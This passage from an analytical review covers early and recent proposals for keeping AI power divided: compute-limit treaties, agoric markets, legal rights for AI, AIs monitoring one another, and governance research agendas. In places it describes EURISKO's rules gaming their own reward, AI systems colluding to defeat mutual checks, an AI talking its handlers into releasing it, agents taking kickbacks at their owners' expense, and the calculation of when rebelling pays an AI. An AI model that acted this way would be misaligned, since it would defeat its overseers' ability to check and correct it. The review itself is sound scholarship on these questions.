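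Two proposals from 2018 called for new international bodies. In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) suggested that a United Nations agency build the world's "first and only AGI", with the International Space Station as the model for cooperation. Countries would contribute money and resources, and the project would impose safety requirements at every stage. Members could watch one another's work inside the project, but someone would still have to make sure that no second AGI was built elsewhere. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy warned that small groups might be able to build one. Drawing on Critch's theorem about machines with two owners, they also asked whether the benefits would stay equal if some members had better information or misled the rest.

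Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, updated their 2018 proposal for an international agency to regulate AI. They deferred concrete steps and policies on particular issues until the idea had enough international support, so the proposal didn't specify what inspectors would check.

### How few people were working on this

When readers discussed Shulman's paper online, one asked whether anyone was developing a protocol for international regulation of AI. Another advised against trying, because asking powerful people for rules against AI might convince them that they needed to build it. A friend of Tomasik's had the same worry. Tomasik thought the danger was small, since governments and filmgoers already knew of the idea of superpowerful AI, and early discussion would give states more time to negotiate. But he also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who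 had found some support for the worry at the US military academy at West Point. The consensus among the cadets and staff there was that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

An online discussion is weak evidence about the size of a field, but the lists of authors also suggest that it was small. Each of the early works described so far had one or two authors. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020), a white paper based on a 2018 meeting about AGI and the great powers, had ten, including Armstrong and Yampolskiy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a later report on how to check compliance with AI agreements, had 27.

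### The 2025 draft agreement

Inspectors can now look for the specialised chips used to train the most capable AI systems, since training requires thousands of them and only a few companies make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that relies on this fact in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The team, based at MIRI, wanted to halt progress towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely, which might take decades. They reported that many experts see about a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, which is more than 30,000 times the risk that Compton reportedly considered too high.

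The United States and China would lead the coalition. The draft limits how many arithmetic operations developers may use to train an AI system.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

A lower limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models. The main limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so it would have ruled out some systems that existed in 2025. Arms control offers precedents for numerical limits, such as the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons.

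To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would still count until the coalition certified its destruction. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters by tracking chip sales and electricity use and by encouraging whistleblowers.

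Inspectors would be present wherever a developer planned a training run between the two limits. They would check that the code used only approved methods, but they could not take data away. Shulman and Armstrong had imagined a government project like the Manhattan Project, and one reader of their draft asked whether companies might race too. Since companies now build most of the leading systems, each government would have to impose the treaty's rules on its own firms, as the United States did with chemical companies after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

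Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities. At full capacity, such a cluster performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so it would need two years to reach the main limit. But they cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If this continued, a system that would take the cluster two years to produce today could take 81 days after two years of progress, and nine days after four.

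The draft would therefore also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and reports from whistleblowers. The treaty would require some of the monitoring of scientists that Shulman and Armstrong considered very intrusive, though for far fewer people.

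### Which obstacles have eased

The difficulty of finding AI research has eased the most. McGinnis's garage and Hughes's missing facility poorly describe how companies train the leading systems today. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require data centre owners to hand over records of chip use. A large training run can also leave evidence before the model is finished.

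This advantage may not last, because a new approach to AI might need much less hardware. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when people use them, without a new training run. A treaty that limits only training would not restrict this kind of progress.

Inspectors would also struggle to tell permitted work from banned work. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that separating benign AI activities from dangerous ones is a challenge. The same cluster might serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check whether a developer had stayed below a limit, inspectors might have to examine chip inventories, network traffic and the training itself, which could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its weak points are. *Verification for International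 AI Governance* lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main challenges.

Daley warns that attempts to solve this problem can make it worse. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI can help inspectors analyse the evidence they collect, but it can also help them infer secrets from it. Shulman and Armstrong hoped AI would help with enforcement, but Daley's argument suggests it could also give states new reasons to refuse inspections.

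Daley's remedy is to design monitoring that reveals whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this would work for a whole treaty with a state that has its own intelligence agencies.

Late punishment is still a serious problem. Daley writes that if inspectors discover a banned training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". Keeping chips in declared facilities would make it easier to disable them after a violation. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could openly abandon the agreement and start training with the chips it already had, leaving others little time to stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such an attempt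 by a decade or more, but the draft agreement keeps them so that people can go on using existing AI.

Political obstacles also remain. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications.

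A state that expects to win a lasting advantage has little reason to accept even monitoring. Daley thinks states are most likely to accept it when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A close race can tempt both sides to neglect safety, as the 2013 model showed, but it may also make them more willing to accept inspections.

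The parties to an agreement would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government chose its number by a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not by a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never settled on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

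## Law, markets and mutual monitoring among many AI systems

Some proposals from before 2019 would restrain AI systems themselves, rather than bind states by treaty, in a world where many owners already have such systems. Their supporters wanted power to stay divided and relied on property law, trade and mutual scrutiny to keep the peace.

### Software that cannot steal

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), the computer scientist Mark Miller and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler proposed running large computer systems as markets, which they called "agoric" systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs would own memory and processor time, charge one another for services and pass the costs on to their users.

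A computer can make theft impossible, whereas human law can only punish it. In an agoric system, no program can read or alter another's contents. A program can contact another only if it created that program, if its own creator gave it access, or if a program that already had access shared that access. A faulty or hostile program can therefore misuse only what others have entrusted to it.

Ownership also limits waste. A simple scheduler gives every running process an equal turn on the processor. If two programs share a machine and one makes eight copies of itself, that program and its copies get 90 percent of the time. In an agoric system, the program and its copies would have to share whatever time the program had bought.

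A companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), compares markets with nature. Predators take food by force, so they evolve better teeth and their prey evolve better armour. Programs that cannot use force must offer something others want. They could still cheat by selling worthless services, so Miller and Drexler expected customers to become wary and agencies to sell information about sellers' records. A seller with a reputation to protect is in effect playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the whole community.

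They also discussed EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, as an early case of software gaming its own rules. EURISKO contained rules of thumb that judged how interesting other rules were, and it gave more processing time to those judged interesting. One rule reached the top score by listing itself as a creator of every rule judged interesting. Miller and Drexler expected that if Lenat banned direct self-reward, "conspiracies" of rules that rewarded one another would appear instead. Their remedy was a currency that programs could not create. If a ring of programs has 100 units and pays 5 per round for processing, it runs out of money after 20 rounds, however its members pass the money around, unless an outsider pays them for something.

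This bankrupts rings that produce nothing, but not programs that make money by colluding to overcharge or deceive their customers. The rules also bind only programs that run on top of the secure foundation. Miller and Drexler acknowledged that a program running beneath the foundation can ignore the rules and "wreak havoc". A very capable AI might get beneath it by finding a flaw in the hardware or by persuading an administrator to change the rules.

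Miller and Drexler mainly wanted more efficient and flexible software, so their papers are a borderline case of mitigation work, as is the game theory of software agents. They admitted that nobody had built such a system. They thought computer systems were still small enough for programmers to plan centrally, and that the overhead of keeping accounts outweighed the benefits.

### Could one project outgrow the market?

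A market cannot restrain a member that no longer needs the others. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether an AI project could become that independent. Their blog posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), in which "foom" means very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights,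 which usually build up across a large community, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that competitors differ in how quickly they can use their output to improve further. He thought this feedback, together with the advantages of early success, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. An AI that redesigns itself improves the mind doing the research, whereas Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains.

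Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about much of what determines the size of a lead. Hanson listed factors that keep competitors close together, such as leaked information, shared standards, shares in one another's firms and reliance on one another for inputs. He also listed factors that let one competitor pull ahead, such as a few crucial design choices or a resource that the first arrival can grab and defend. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky projects, as well as outside forces that break up monopolies.

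Hanson concluded that anyone who fears domination by one competitor should promote whatever keeps competitors evenly matched. His historical evidence was mixed. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but the gains from farming and industry were more widely spread. He attributed this wider spread mainly to better flows of information. One drawback of evenly matched competitors is that they may cut back on safety, as in the models of AI races described earlier.

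### Shared law instead of shared values

If many AI systems coexist, some will probably have goals that people dislike. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argued that this matters less than most AI safety researchers believed. He was responding to a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values.

He pointed out that someone forced to move abroad would look for a country with useful work, affordable goods and protection from theft and violence, rather than one whose people gave the right answers to surveys about their values. In his view, people should want the same from robots. While robots are roughly as capable as humans, the two can trade under a law both accept. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees in a foreign country, with little to sell but with savings that the law protects.

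Hanson's main condition was that robots keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves. Suppose AI systems own 95 percent of all wealth and humans own 5 percent. Robbing the humans would give the AI systems everything. But if the robbery made them trust their own property rights less, and the economy shrank by more than 5 percent as a result, they would end up with less than they started with. This deterrent would disappear if they could take from humans without making any AI feel less secure. Many people in history have respected property among themselves while taking it from outsiders.

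Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society in which copies of human minds, called ems, do nearly all the work and ordinary humans live off their investments. Ems would start with human habits and memories of human law, so it is easier to imagine them sharing a legal system with humans than to imagine machines built from scratch doing so.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson compared his approach with the ideal of proving that AI systems and all their successors will always have benign values. He thought it would be far easier and safer for older generations to make and enforce contracts that pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. A reader objected that property is only a social convention. Humans alone could not enforce these contracts against much stronger parties, so some AI systems would have to side with them.

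One reader of the 2009 post asked what would happen if robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and added that a fair market needs effective ways to prevent centralised power. Another argued that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. Hanson could answer that even a selfish robot obeys a law that others enforce, but that holds only while no robot or alliance of robots is stronger than the enforcers.

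A further reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, compares what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if the economy's greatest wish were to please them. Shared values would be worth far more than trade. That is a good reason to keep working on alignment, but it doesn't show what to do about systems whose alignment has failed.

### AI systems that watch one another

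Law also requires somebody to notice violations. The novelist and physicist David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that if the powerful can watch citizens, citizens should be able to watch them back. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. Applied to AI, it means that rival systems have reasons to expose one another's misconduct, so people do not have to outsmart an AI themselves. This works only if the rivals have similar abilities and gain more by reporting a crime than by joining in.

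In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies advanced technologies, accepted that two-way surveillance could limit abuses but thought it would destroy privacy. They preferred an automatic network that reveals information to people only when it detects something all parties have agreed to look for. One precedent was ThinThread, a US National Security Agency monitoring programme that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001.

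Peterson and colleagues wanted the network to stop attacks as well as detect them, and to shut down any watcher that malfunctioned. They were thinking mainly of weapons based on nanotechnology. Every power would have to deploy the system at the same moment, because the first to have it ready could attack the others. Fear of such an attack could lead even peaceful powers to strike first, and the three authors saw "no simple answer" to this.

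Peterson and colleagues took the US Constitution as their model for AI. Its framers set institutions against one another to prevent tyranny, rather than trying to design the best possible ruler, and accepted that this would cause some gridlock. Peterson and colleagues argued that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and states with conflicting aims, and that it serves people imperfectly but fairly well because many of their dealings are voluntary. They also argued that if the makers of the first AGI had enough control to choose its goals, they could also stop it from taking over, and that they should use that control to spread the technology among many parties at once.

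Peterson and colleagues agreed with Bostrom that a sudden leap in AI ability was both more likely and more dangerous than gradual improvement. After such a leap, their plan would depend on the leading developer giving up an enormous advantage.

Enforcing rules among AI systems also depends on secure computers, because the systems will find weaknesses in the software they encounter, including the software that enforces the rules. Peterson and colleagues hoped to rely on mathematical proofs of security, which hold however intelligent the attacker is. Their best example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which has such a proof and withstood a full-scale test attack. But the proof assumes that the hardware matches its description, and a manufacturer could have built in a backdoor. They estimated that hardware that people could check would be at least ten times slower. They did not expect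 companies to adopt it, since even 3 percent overhead usually stops a security measure from spreading.

Peterson and colleagues were more hopeful about blockchains, shared digital records on which insecure programs quickly lose money. Hackers exploited a flaw in one such program, an investment fund called The DAO, to take about $60 million in the currency Ether. The Ethereum community then created a new version of the blockchain in which the theft had never happened. Peterson and colleagues considered this a terrible precedent, because users were supposed to be able to rely on the code. The precedent is especially worrying for humans in an economy run mostly by AI, because a majority could use the same power to take their property.

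Bostrom warned that even an isolated superintelligence might persuade its handlers to release it. Peterson and colleagues thought it implausible that handlers would be so gullible, but suggested testing this in experiments.

### OpenAI's case for many AIs

OpenAI's founders used a similar argument in 2015. According to an account quoted in Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), they discussed over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and decided that many competing systems would keep one another in check. Sam Altman said at the launch that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors", just as most people are good and can together contain the rest. OpenAI wrote on its website that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to MIT Technology Review's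 *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that this plan suits a world where AI improves slowly and is easy to control. Bostrom and others feared a sudden leap, in which the first system to make it could overpower the rest before they caught up. The essay also imagines that elites send every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb, to stop any one country from monopolising the weapons, and that both hemispheres are in ruins within a week.

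The disagreement depends on what one assumes when calculating the chance of disaster. The table gives that chance under different assumptions, supposing each AI system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

| Number of systems | One dangerous system is enough, independent flaws | A majority must be dangerous, independent flaws | A majority must be dangerous, identical flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
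| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% | 10% |

Eleven systems are far safer than one if the good systems can contain the bad ones, but far more dangerous if a single system can cause a disaster before the others stop it. If developers all use the same training methods, their systems may share the same flaws, in which case extra systems add no protection. Collusion has a similar effect, because systems that could have checked one another act together.

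OpenAI's 2018 Charter moved away from this reasoning by promising to help a rival that was close to AGI.

### Services instead of agents

Drexler wanted to avoid building general-purpose agents at all. His report on Comprehensive AI Services appeared in January 2019, just after the cut-off for mitigation work, but he had circulated the main ideas earlier. In 2017, Peterson and colleagues cited his 2015 and 2017 proposals that very advanced AI be applied only to specific kinds of problem.

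In Drexler's picture, an AI service performs a task with limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge, another might check the design, and a third might estimate its cost. Creating new services is also a task, so services can take over AI research. Together they could do everything expected of a superintelligent agent, although no single system would have broad goals of its own.

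People could use AI services to check each other's work. Drexler thought collusion would be hard to sustain among systems that differed in training and information and had no private way to communicate, since a single honest system could expose the others. An owner could ask several systems to look for faults in a plan and reward whichever found one. This approach requires developers to keep the systems separate and different, although it would often be cheaper to have them share one model and one memory.

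The main objection to Drexler's approach is that customers want agents. An assistant that runs a whole project is more convenient than a collection of services that someone has to coordinate, and companies have been building such assistants. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a recent essay that supports the approach, accepts that AI is becoming more agentic. It suggests that specialised AI scientists may eventually become agents too, but this may not matter much if they are part of a system of checks and balances from the start.

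### What humans would have to trade

People who have nothing to offer gain little even from a fair market. Peterson and colleagues expected AGI to make human skills almost worthless and capital extremely productive, so they wanted everyone to own some capital before it arrived. They revived Drexler's 1986 idea of an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space.

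Because nobody owns these resources yet, the plan would not take property from anyone. A trust would hold most of each share and release it gradually, to protect people from foolish early deals. The distribution would happen only once, and parents would provide for their children from their own shares. This would avoid the population trap that Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*.

The plan's weakness is enforcement, because a share in an asteroid has value only if whoever can reach the asteroid respects the claim. An AI company that got there first might prefer to keep the asteroid, so the plan gives people something to trade only if the law already binds the strongest party.

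### Rights for AI systems and markets for their agents

Hanson wanted a law that AI systems would respect, and the law professor Peter Salib argues that AI systems also need rights under such a law. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he says that treating very capable AI systems as their makers' property probably increases the risk of catastrophe. He and a co-author instead propose giving AI systems a few private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property.

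An AI that owns nothing, and that its owner can switch off or retrain at will, has little to lose by rebelling. Suppose a rebellion has a 20 percent chance of success, and is worth 100 to the AI if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so that it is worth 20 on average. An AI that gets nothing from cooperating does better by rebelling, but one with property and future earnings worth 30, which it would lose by rebelling, does better by cooperating.

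Even with these rights, the AI would do better to rebel if its chance of success rose above 30 percent. Salib's approach therefore works only if humans remain fairly strong, and the rights could weaken humans over time. AI systems that can own property can also save, invest and buy influence, and they may eventually control most of the economy without breaking any law.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes another revival, a proposal called "Gaming the Future", which would extend the institutions that help people cooperate to include AI systems. A personal AI representing someone could search constantly for useful deals, negotiate with other people's AIs and check whether those AIs would keep their promises, perhaps by reading their code. This would make it easier to find partners, agree terms and enforce contracts. The Foresight Institute offers grants for technologies that could support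 such a world.

The arrangement works only if each agent is about as capable as the agents it bargains with and loyal to its owner. Otherwise the better agent's owner gets most of the gains, or the agents profit at their owners' expense. A buyer's agent might accept a high price in return for a secret payment from the seller's agent. Miller and Drexler's fixed currency would not prevent this kickback, because the money would come from the buyer.

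## AI governance research agendas before 2019

Most proposals described so far deal with a single mechanism, such as a treaty, a market or a promise to stop competing. In 2017 and 2018 a few researchers tried to list all the questions that governments and AI developers would have to answer, and looked for theories that might help. They mostly assumed that people would hold power through states and companies and use AI systems as tools, whereas in the research on program games and surrogate goals, the AI systems themselves bargain.

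### Dafoe's agenda

The political scientist Allan Dafoe published the fullest list of research questions in *AI Governance* (2018), which he first drafted in July 2017 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He defined AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. AI safety researchers ask how to build a safe system, while governance researchers ask what would give its builders the incentives, time and support to do so.

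Dafoe asked readers to imagine that in a year's time, a leading lab concludes that a major effort would probably give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in areas such as persuasion, cyber operations or AI research itself. The lab doesn't know which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. He wanted researchers to work out beforehand what to advise the lab, its rivals and their governments.

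Dafoe named four possible catastrophes: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI with the wrong goals, and the gradual loss of what people value because anyone who pursues it falls behind competitors. The last is close to Bostrom's fear about evolution. War between great powers and harmful competition both require several powers, so Dafoe was not thinking only of one all-powerful AI.

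The agenda has three parts, which he compared to planning a city. Research on the "technical landscape" is like studying the price and strength of steel. Research on "AI politics" is like studying how developers, residents and businesses pursue conflicting interests. "Ideal governance" is like the master plan they might all accept.

Several of the technical questions are relevant to whether a multipolar world could last. One is whether AI will make attack more expensive than defence, which Dafoe thought would generally make such a world more stable. Others are whether AI could mediate disputes, monitor agreements without exposing secrets, or enforce contracts between great powers, which no strong legal system governs.

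Dafoe also asked how much safety adds to the cost of developing a system. He described views on which preventing a catastrophe adds 1 to 10 percent, 10 to 100 percent, or more than 100 percent. Existing institutions may cope if safety is cheap and a small gain in performance brings little extra profit or power. If safety is expensive or such a gain is worth a great deal, the world may need far more radical arrangements. Christiano wanted to drive the cost of safety towards zero, while Dafoe treated it as an unknown that determines how hard the political problem is.

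### Starting and stopping a race

Dafoe thought it plausible that AI races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but asked whether this held in general. He also asked whether a leader could keep its lead by closing off its research, which states might form alliances, and what could set off a race. The Soviet satellite Sputnik showed that the public can start one. American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade people that the satellite was not significant, but within months public alarm had changed the country's technology policy.

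Dafoe suggested six conditions that would make international cooperation on AI more likely:

1. The parties see large gains from an agreement or large risks without one.
2. They already trust each other.
3. They agree on what counts as compliance.
4. They can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
5. A party that keeps its word loses little if another cheats.
6. Nobody gains much by cheating.

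He thought AI looked worse than other fields on the last four. It might do better on the first if governments came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human survival. On the second, he noted that China and the West were getting on well compared with the rivals in other arms races.

Dafoe then outlined four kinds of international body, each stronger than the one before. The first would only set safety standards, which he considered almost certainly feasible and worth doing. The second would also inspect, rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions, much as the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency do. The third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would control AI development directly and have a monopoly on it, like the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed for nuclear materials in 1946. Dafoe asked what might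 persuade great powers to give up that much control, but did not offer an answer.

### Theories borrowed from the study of war

Dafoe's questions about races and treaties resemble questions that scholars of international relations had studied for decades. After running a two-week research camp at Yale in May 2018, Remco Zwetsloot collected their work in *Syllabus* (2018) for people interested in AI. The table pairs some of the theories on his list with questions from Dafoe's agenda.

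| Theory | What it explains | Related question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Why parties that would all gain from a deal may fail to agree on one | Could AI help rivals find good deals or bind themselves to keep them? |
| Verification and enforcement | When parties can detect and punish cheating | Can outsiders check a system without learning its secrets? |
| Deterrence and assurance | How a state shows that it will resist pressure but has limited aims | How could an AI coalition convince others that it is not a threat? |
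| Offence-defence balance | Whether a technology favours attackers or defenders | Will AI make attack cheaper than defence? |
| Norms, institutions and regimes | Which forms of cooperation emerge, and when | Should an international body set standards, inspect, enforce or take control? |

Deterrence and assurance can conflict. A state that builds up its AI forces to show that it won't give in may also convince its rival that it plans to attack. If it holds back to reassure the rival, it may look weak.

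Zwetsloot acknowledged that almost none of these readings mention AI. He found little work on arms control for AI, and only three papers to recommend on AI races, including Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. He warned that "none go very deep". He also pointed out ways the older theories might not fit AI. Missiles take money from other things a government wants, whereas investment in AI can pay for itself commercially, so a state has less financial reason to accept limits on AI than on missiles. The mechanisms for verifying nuclear agreements may not work for AI either.

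These theories are about states run by people. Zwetsloot's list includes no research on program games, in which agents can read each other's code, although such agents might solve commitment problems that states cannot. The game theorists and the governance researchers studied the same obstacles to cooperation, mostly without using each other's results.

### One dominant power or several

Dafoe left open whether power would stay divided. He asked whether, instead of agreeing to a treaty, one side in a race could form a winning coalition, or could "stabilise" the world by itself without risking catastrophe. He referred readers to his section on ideal governance for the desirable properties of a "candidate world hegemon", a power that dominates all the others.

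That section doesn't describe a hegemon in detail. Dafoe wrote that a "cooperating multipolar world" might be able to keep people safe from badly designed AI and other dangerous technology, but that safety might instead require concentrated power. He asked which arrangement would restrict people least. He also listed protections against dictatorship and the tyranny of a majority, such as elections, independent courts, constitutional rights and the division of power. A comparison of a singleton with a multipolar world would have belonged in the part on ideal governance, which he called the least developed part of the agenda.

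The agenda still counts as mitigation work, because much of it is about how several powers could cooperate. Dafoe also identified "systemic risks", bad outcomes that emerge from many competing and cooperating agents even if no single AI system malfunctions, and called this perspective "relatively neglected". He and Zwetsloot developed the idea in a 2019 article on structural risk.

### Twelve goals for policy

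Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, set out what a good policy should achieve. They had been revising the paper since 2016, and one draft was called *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's existing priorities, whatever those were, and did not defend a particular ideology.

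| Area | Goals |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Timely progress; safe AI; drastic stabilising measures if nothing else would prevent catastrophe; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; at least a little generosity; continuity in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new minds |
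| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; fast decisions; adaptable rules |

The goal of a little generosity fits both a singleton and a multipolar world. Bostrom and colleagues call it "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. An extremely rich state might give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1 percent of its income, a share that would change little if a poor state gave it away. They calculated that 5 percent of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, about six doublings.

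They noted two ways to secure this generosity: many actors with different values could each have some influence, or one extremely powerful actor could be at least slightly generous. Having many actors makes it more likely that at least one will give something. If each actor has an independent 30 percent chance of giving nothing, the chance that nobody gives anything is 30 percent with one actor and about six in a million with ten. But intense competition could remove this advantage by making every actor feel unable to spare even 0.1 percent of its resources.

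Other goals favour either a singleton or a world of many powerful AI systems. The drastic measures might include giving one or more actors the option of establishing a singleton, and Bostrom and colleagues suggested that it could make sense to prefer a path that gives someone a decisive strategic advantage to use if necessary. Continuity favours a world of many systems, because it means avoiding unnecessary concentration of power. They argued that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

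These two goals conflict in practice, because whoever can establish a singleton in an emergency may also be able to do so when there is no emergency. The paper doesn't settle who would decide that the danger was great enough.

Fast decisions are also easier for a singleton. Bostrom and colleagues wanted the world to be able to impose global rules much faster than states usually negotiate treaties. As an alternative, they allowed for slowing AI development until ordinary negotiation could keep up, which is probably more realistic for a world of several powers.

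Decisions about digital minds also require coordination. If digital minds could vote, one of them could copy itself until it outvoted everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that voters could share their voting rights with the minds they create, so that a voter and its three copies would each have a quarter of a vote. A country could adopt this rule alone. Protecting digital workers from mistreatment is harder, because a country might lose business to others that lack such protections.

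They also worried that if an AI could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, consent would no longer show that a deal was fair. This concern applies to any plan that relies on voluntary agreements. They suggested that a person's consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. The trading arrangements that Hanson and the Foresight Institute favoured would need some such protection.

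Bostrom and colleagues said their list of policy goals was incomplete and left concrete policies to later researchers. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* criticizes them for not making clear what share of the important goals they thought they had found. The list can help people compare proposals, but it doesn't include a way to weigh one goal against another.

### Principles and meetings

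In January 2017, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, produced 23 principles for AI. Under these principles, teams that develop AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible," and people should share its economic gains broadly. Whoever controls highly advanced AI should also respect and improve the social and civic processes that keep a society healthy. This principle limits how the powerful may behave but doesn't specify how many of them there should be. None of these principles includes a way to check compliance or a penalty for breaking it.

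Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, described a workshop in Tokyo in October 2017 on avoiding the dangers of an AI race. GoodAI used the workshop to prepare a public competition for ideas, due to open in January 2018. The three believed that people were a greater risk than AI itself at that point, and worried that only a select few would benefit from AI.

The Foresight Institute held yearly strategy meetings from 2017 to 2019. According to the Foresight Institute (2022) report on the first, the organisers held it because some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner, which made policy seem more urgent. The 2018 meeting was about coordination between the great powers, especially the United States and China. It recommended cooperating early on concrete, low-stakes issues to set precedents for harder ones.

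The 2019 meeting, held after the cut-off for mitigation work, included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and MIRI, as well as Critch, Hanson and Miller. The report on the meeting by Duettmann and colleagues describes a proposal for AI chips that would produce digital tokens as a record of training. Other countries would take a sudden jump in the number of tokens as a warning that somebody might be pulling ahead, and could then pause or narrow the gap. The participants left open how large a gap would be tolerable. In another session, led by Brian Tse of FHI, participants found no existing mechanism for Chinese and foreign organisations to coordinate on reducing AI risk.

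### Which questions have answers

By the end of 2018, researchers had produced many more questions than answers. The race model's precise results held only under its assumptions. Dafoe presented his six conditions for cooperation as conjectures and described his four international bodies in a sentence or two each. *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, an early attempt to go further, began to outline strategies for cooperation between actors whose preferences differ and are uncertain.

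Researchers have since made progress on some of Dafoe's questions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) answered one with a model in which close races are not always the most dangerous. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) and Daley (2026) studied how to verify an agreement without exposing secrets, a problem that is still only partly solved.

Nobody has found a reliable way to persuade great powers to accept a strong international body, and one of the conditions that Dafoe thought favoured cooperation has weakened. In 2018 he described relations between China and the West as relatively cooperative, but the 2025 Perry World House volume predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AGI approaches, amid a broader strategic rivalry.

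## Whether coordination proposals amounted to seeking a singleton

An international body strong enough to bind the great powers would itself be a great power, so a sceptic could suspect that many early coordination proposals were really plans for central control. If so, many of the researchers discussed so far did not accept a world of many powers. Whether the suspicion is fair depends partly on what counts as a singleton.

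### Two questions to ask of a proposal

Bostrom's definition leads to two questions:

1. Would there be one decision-making agency at the highest level?
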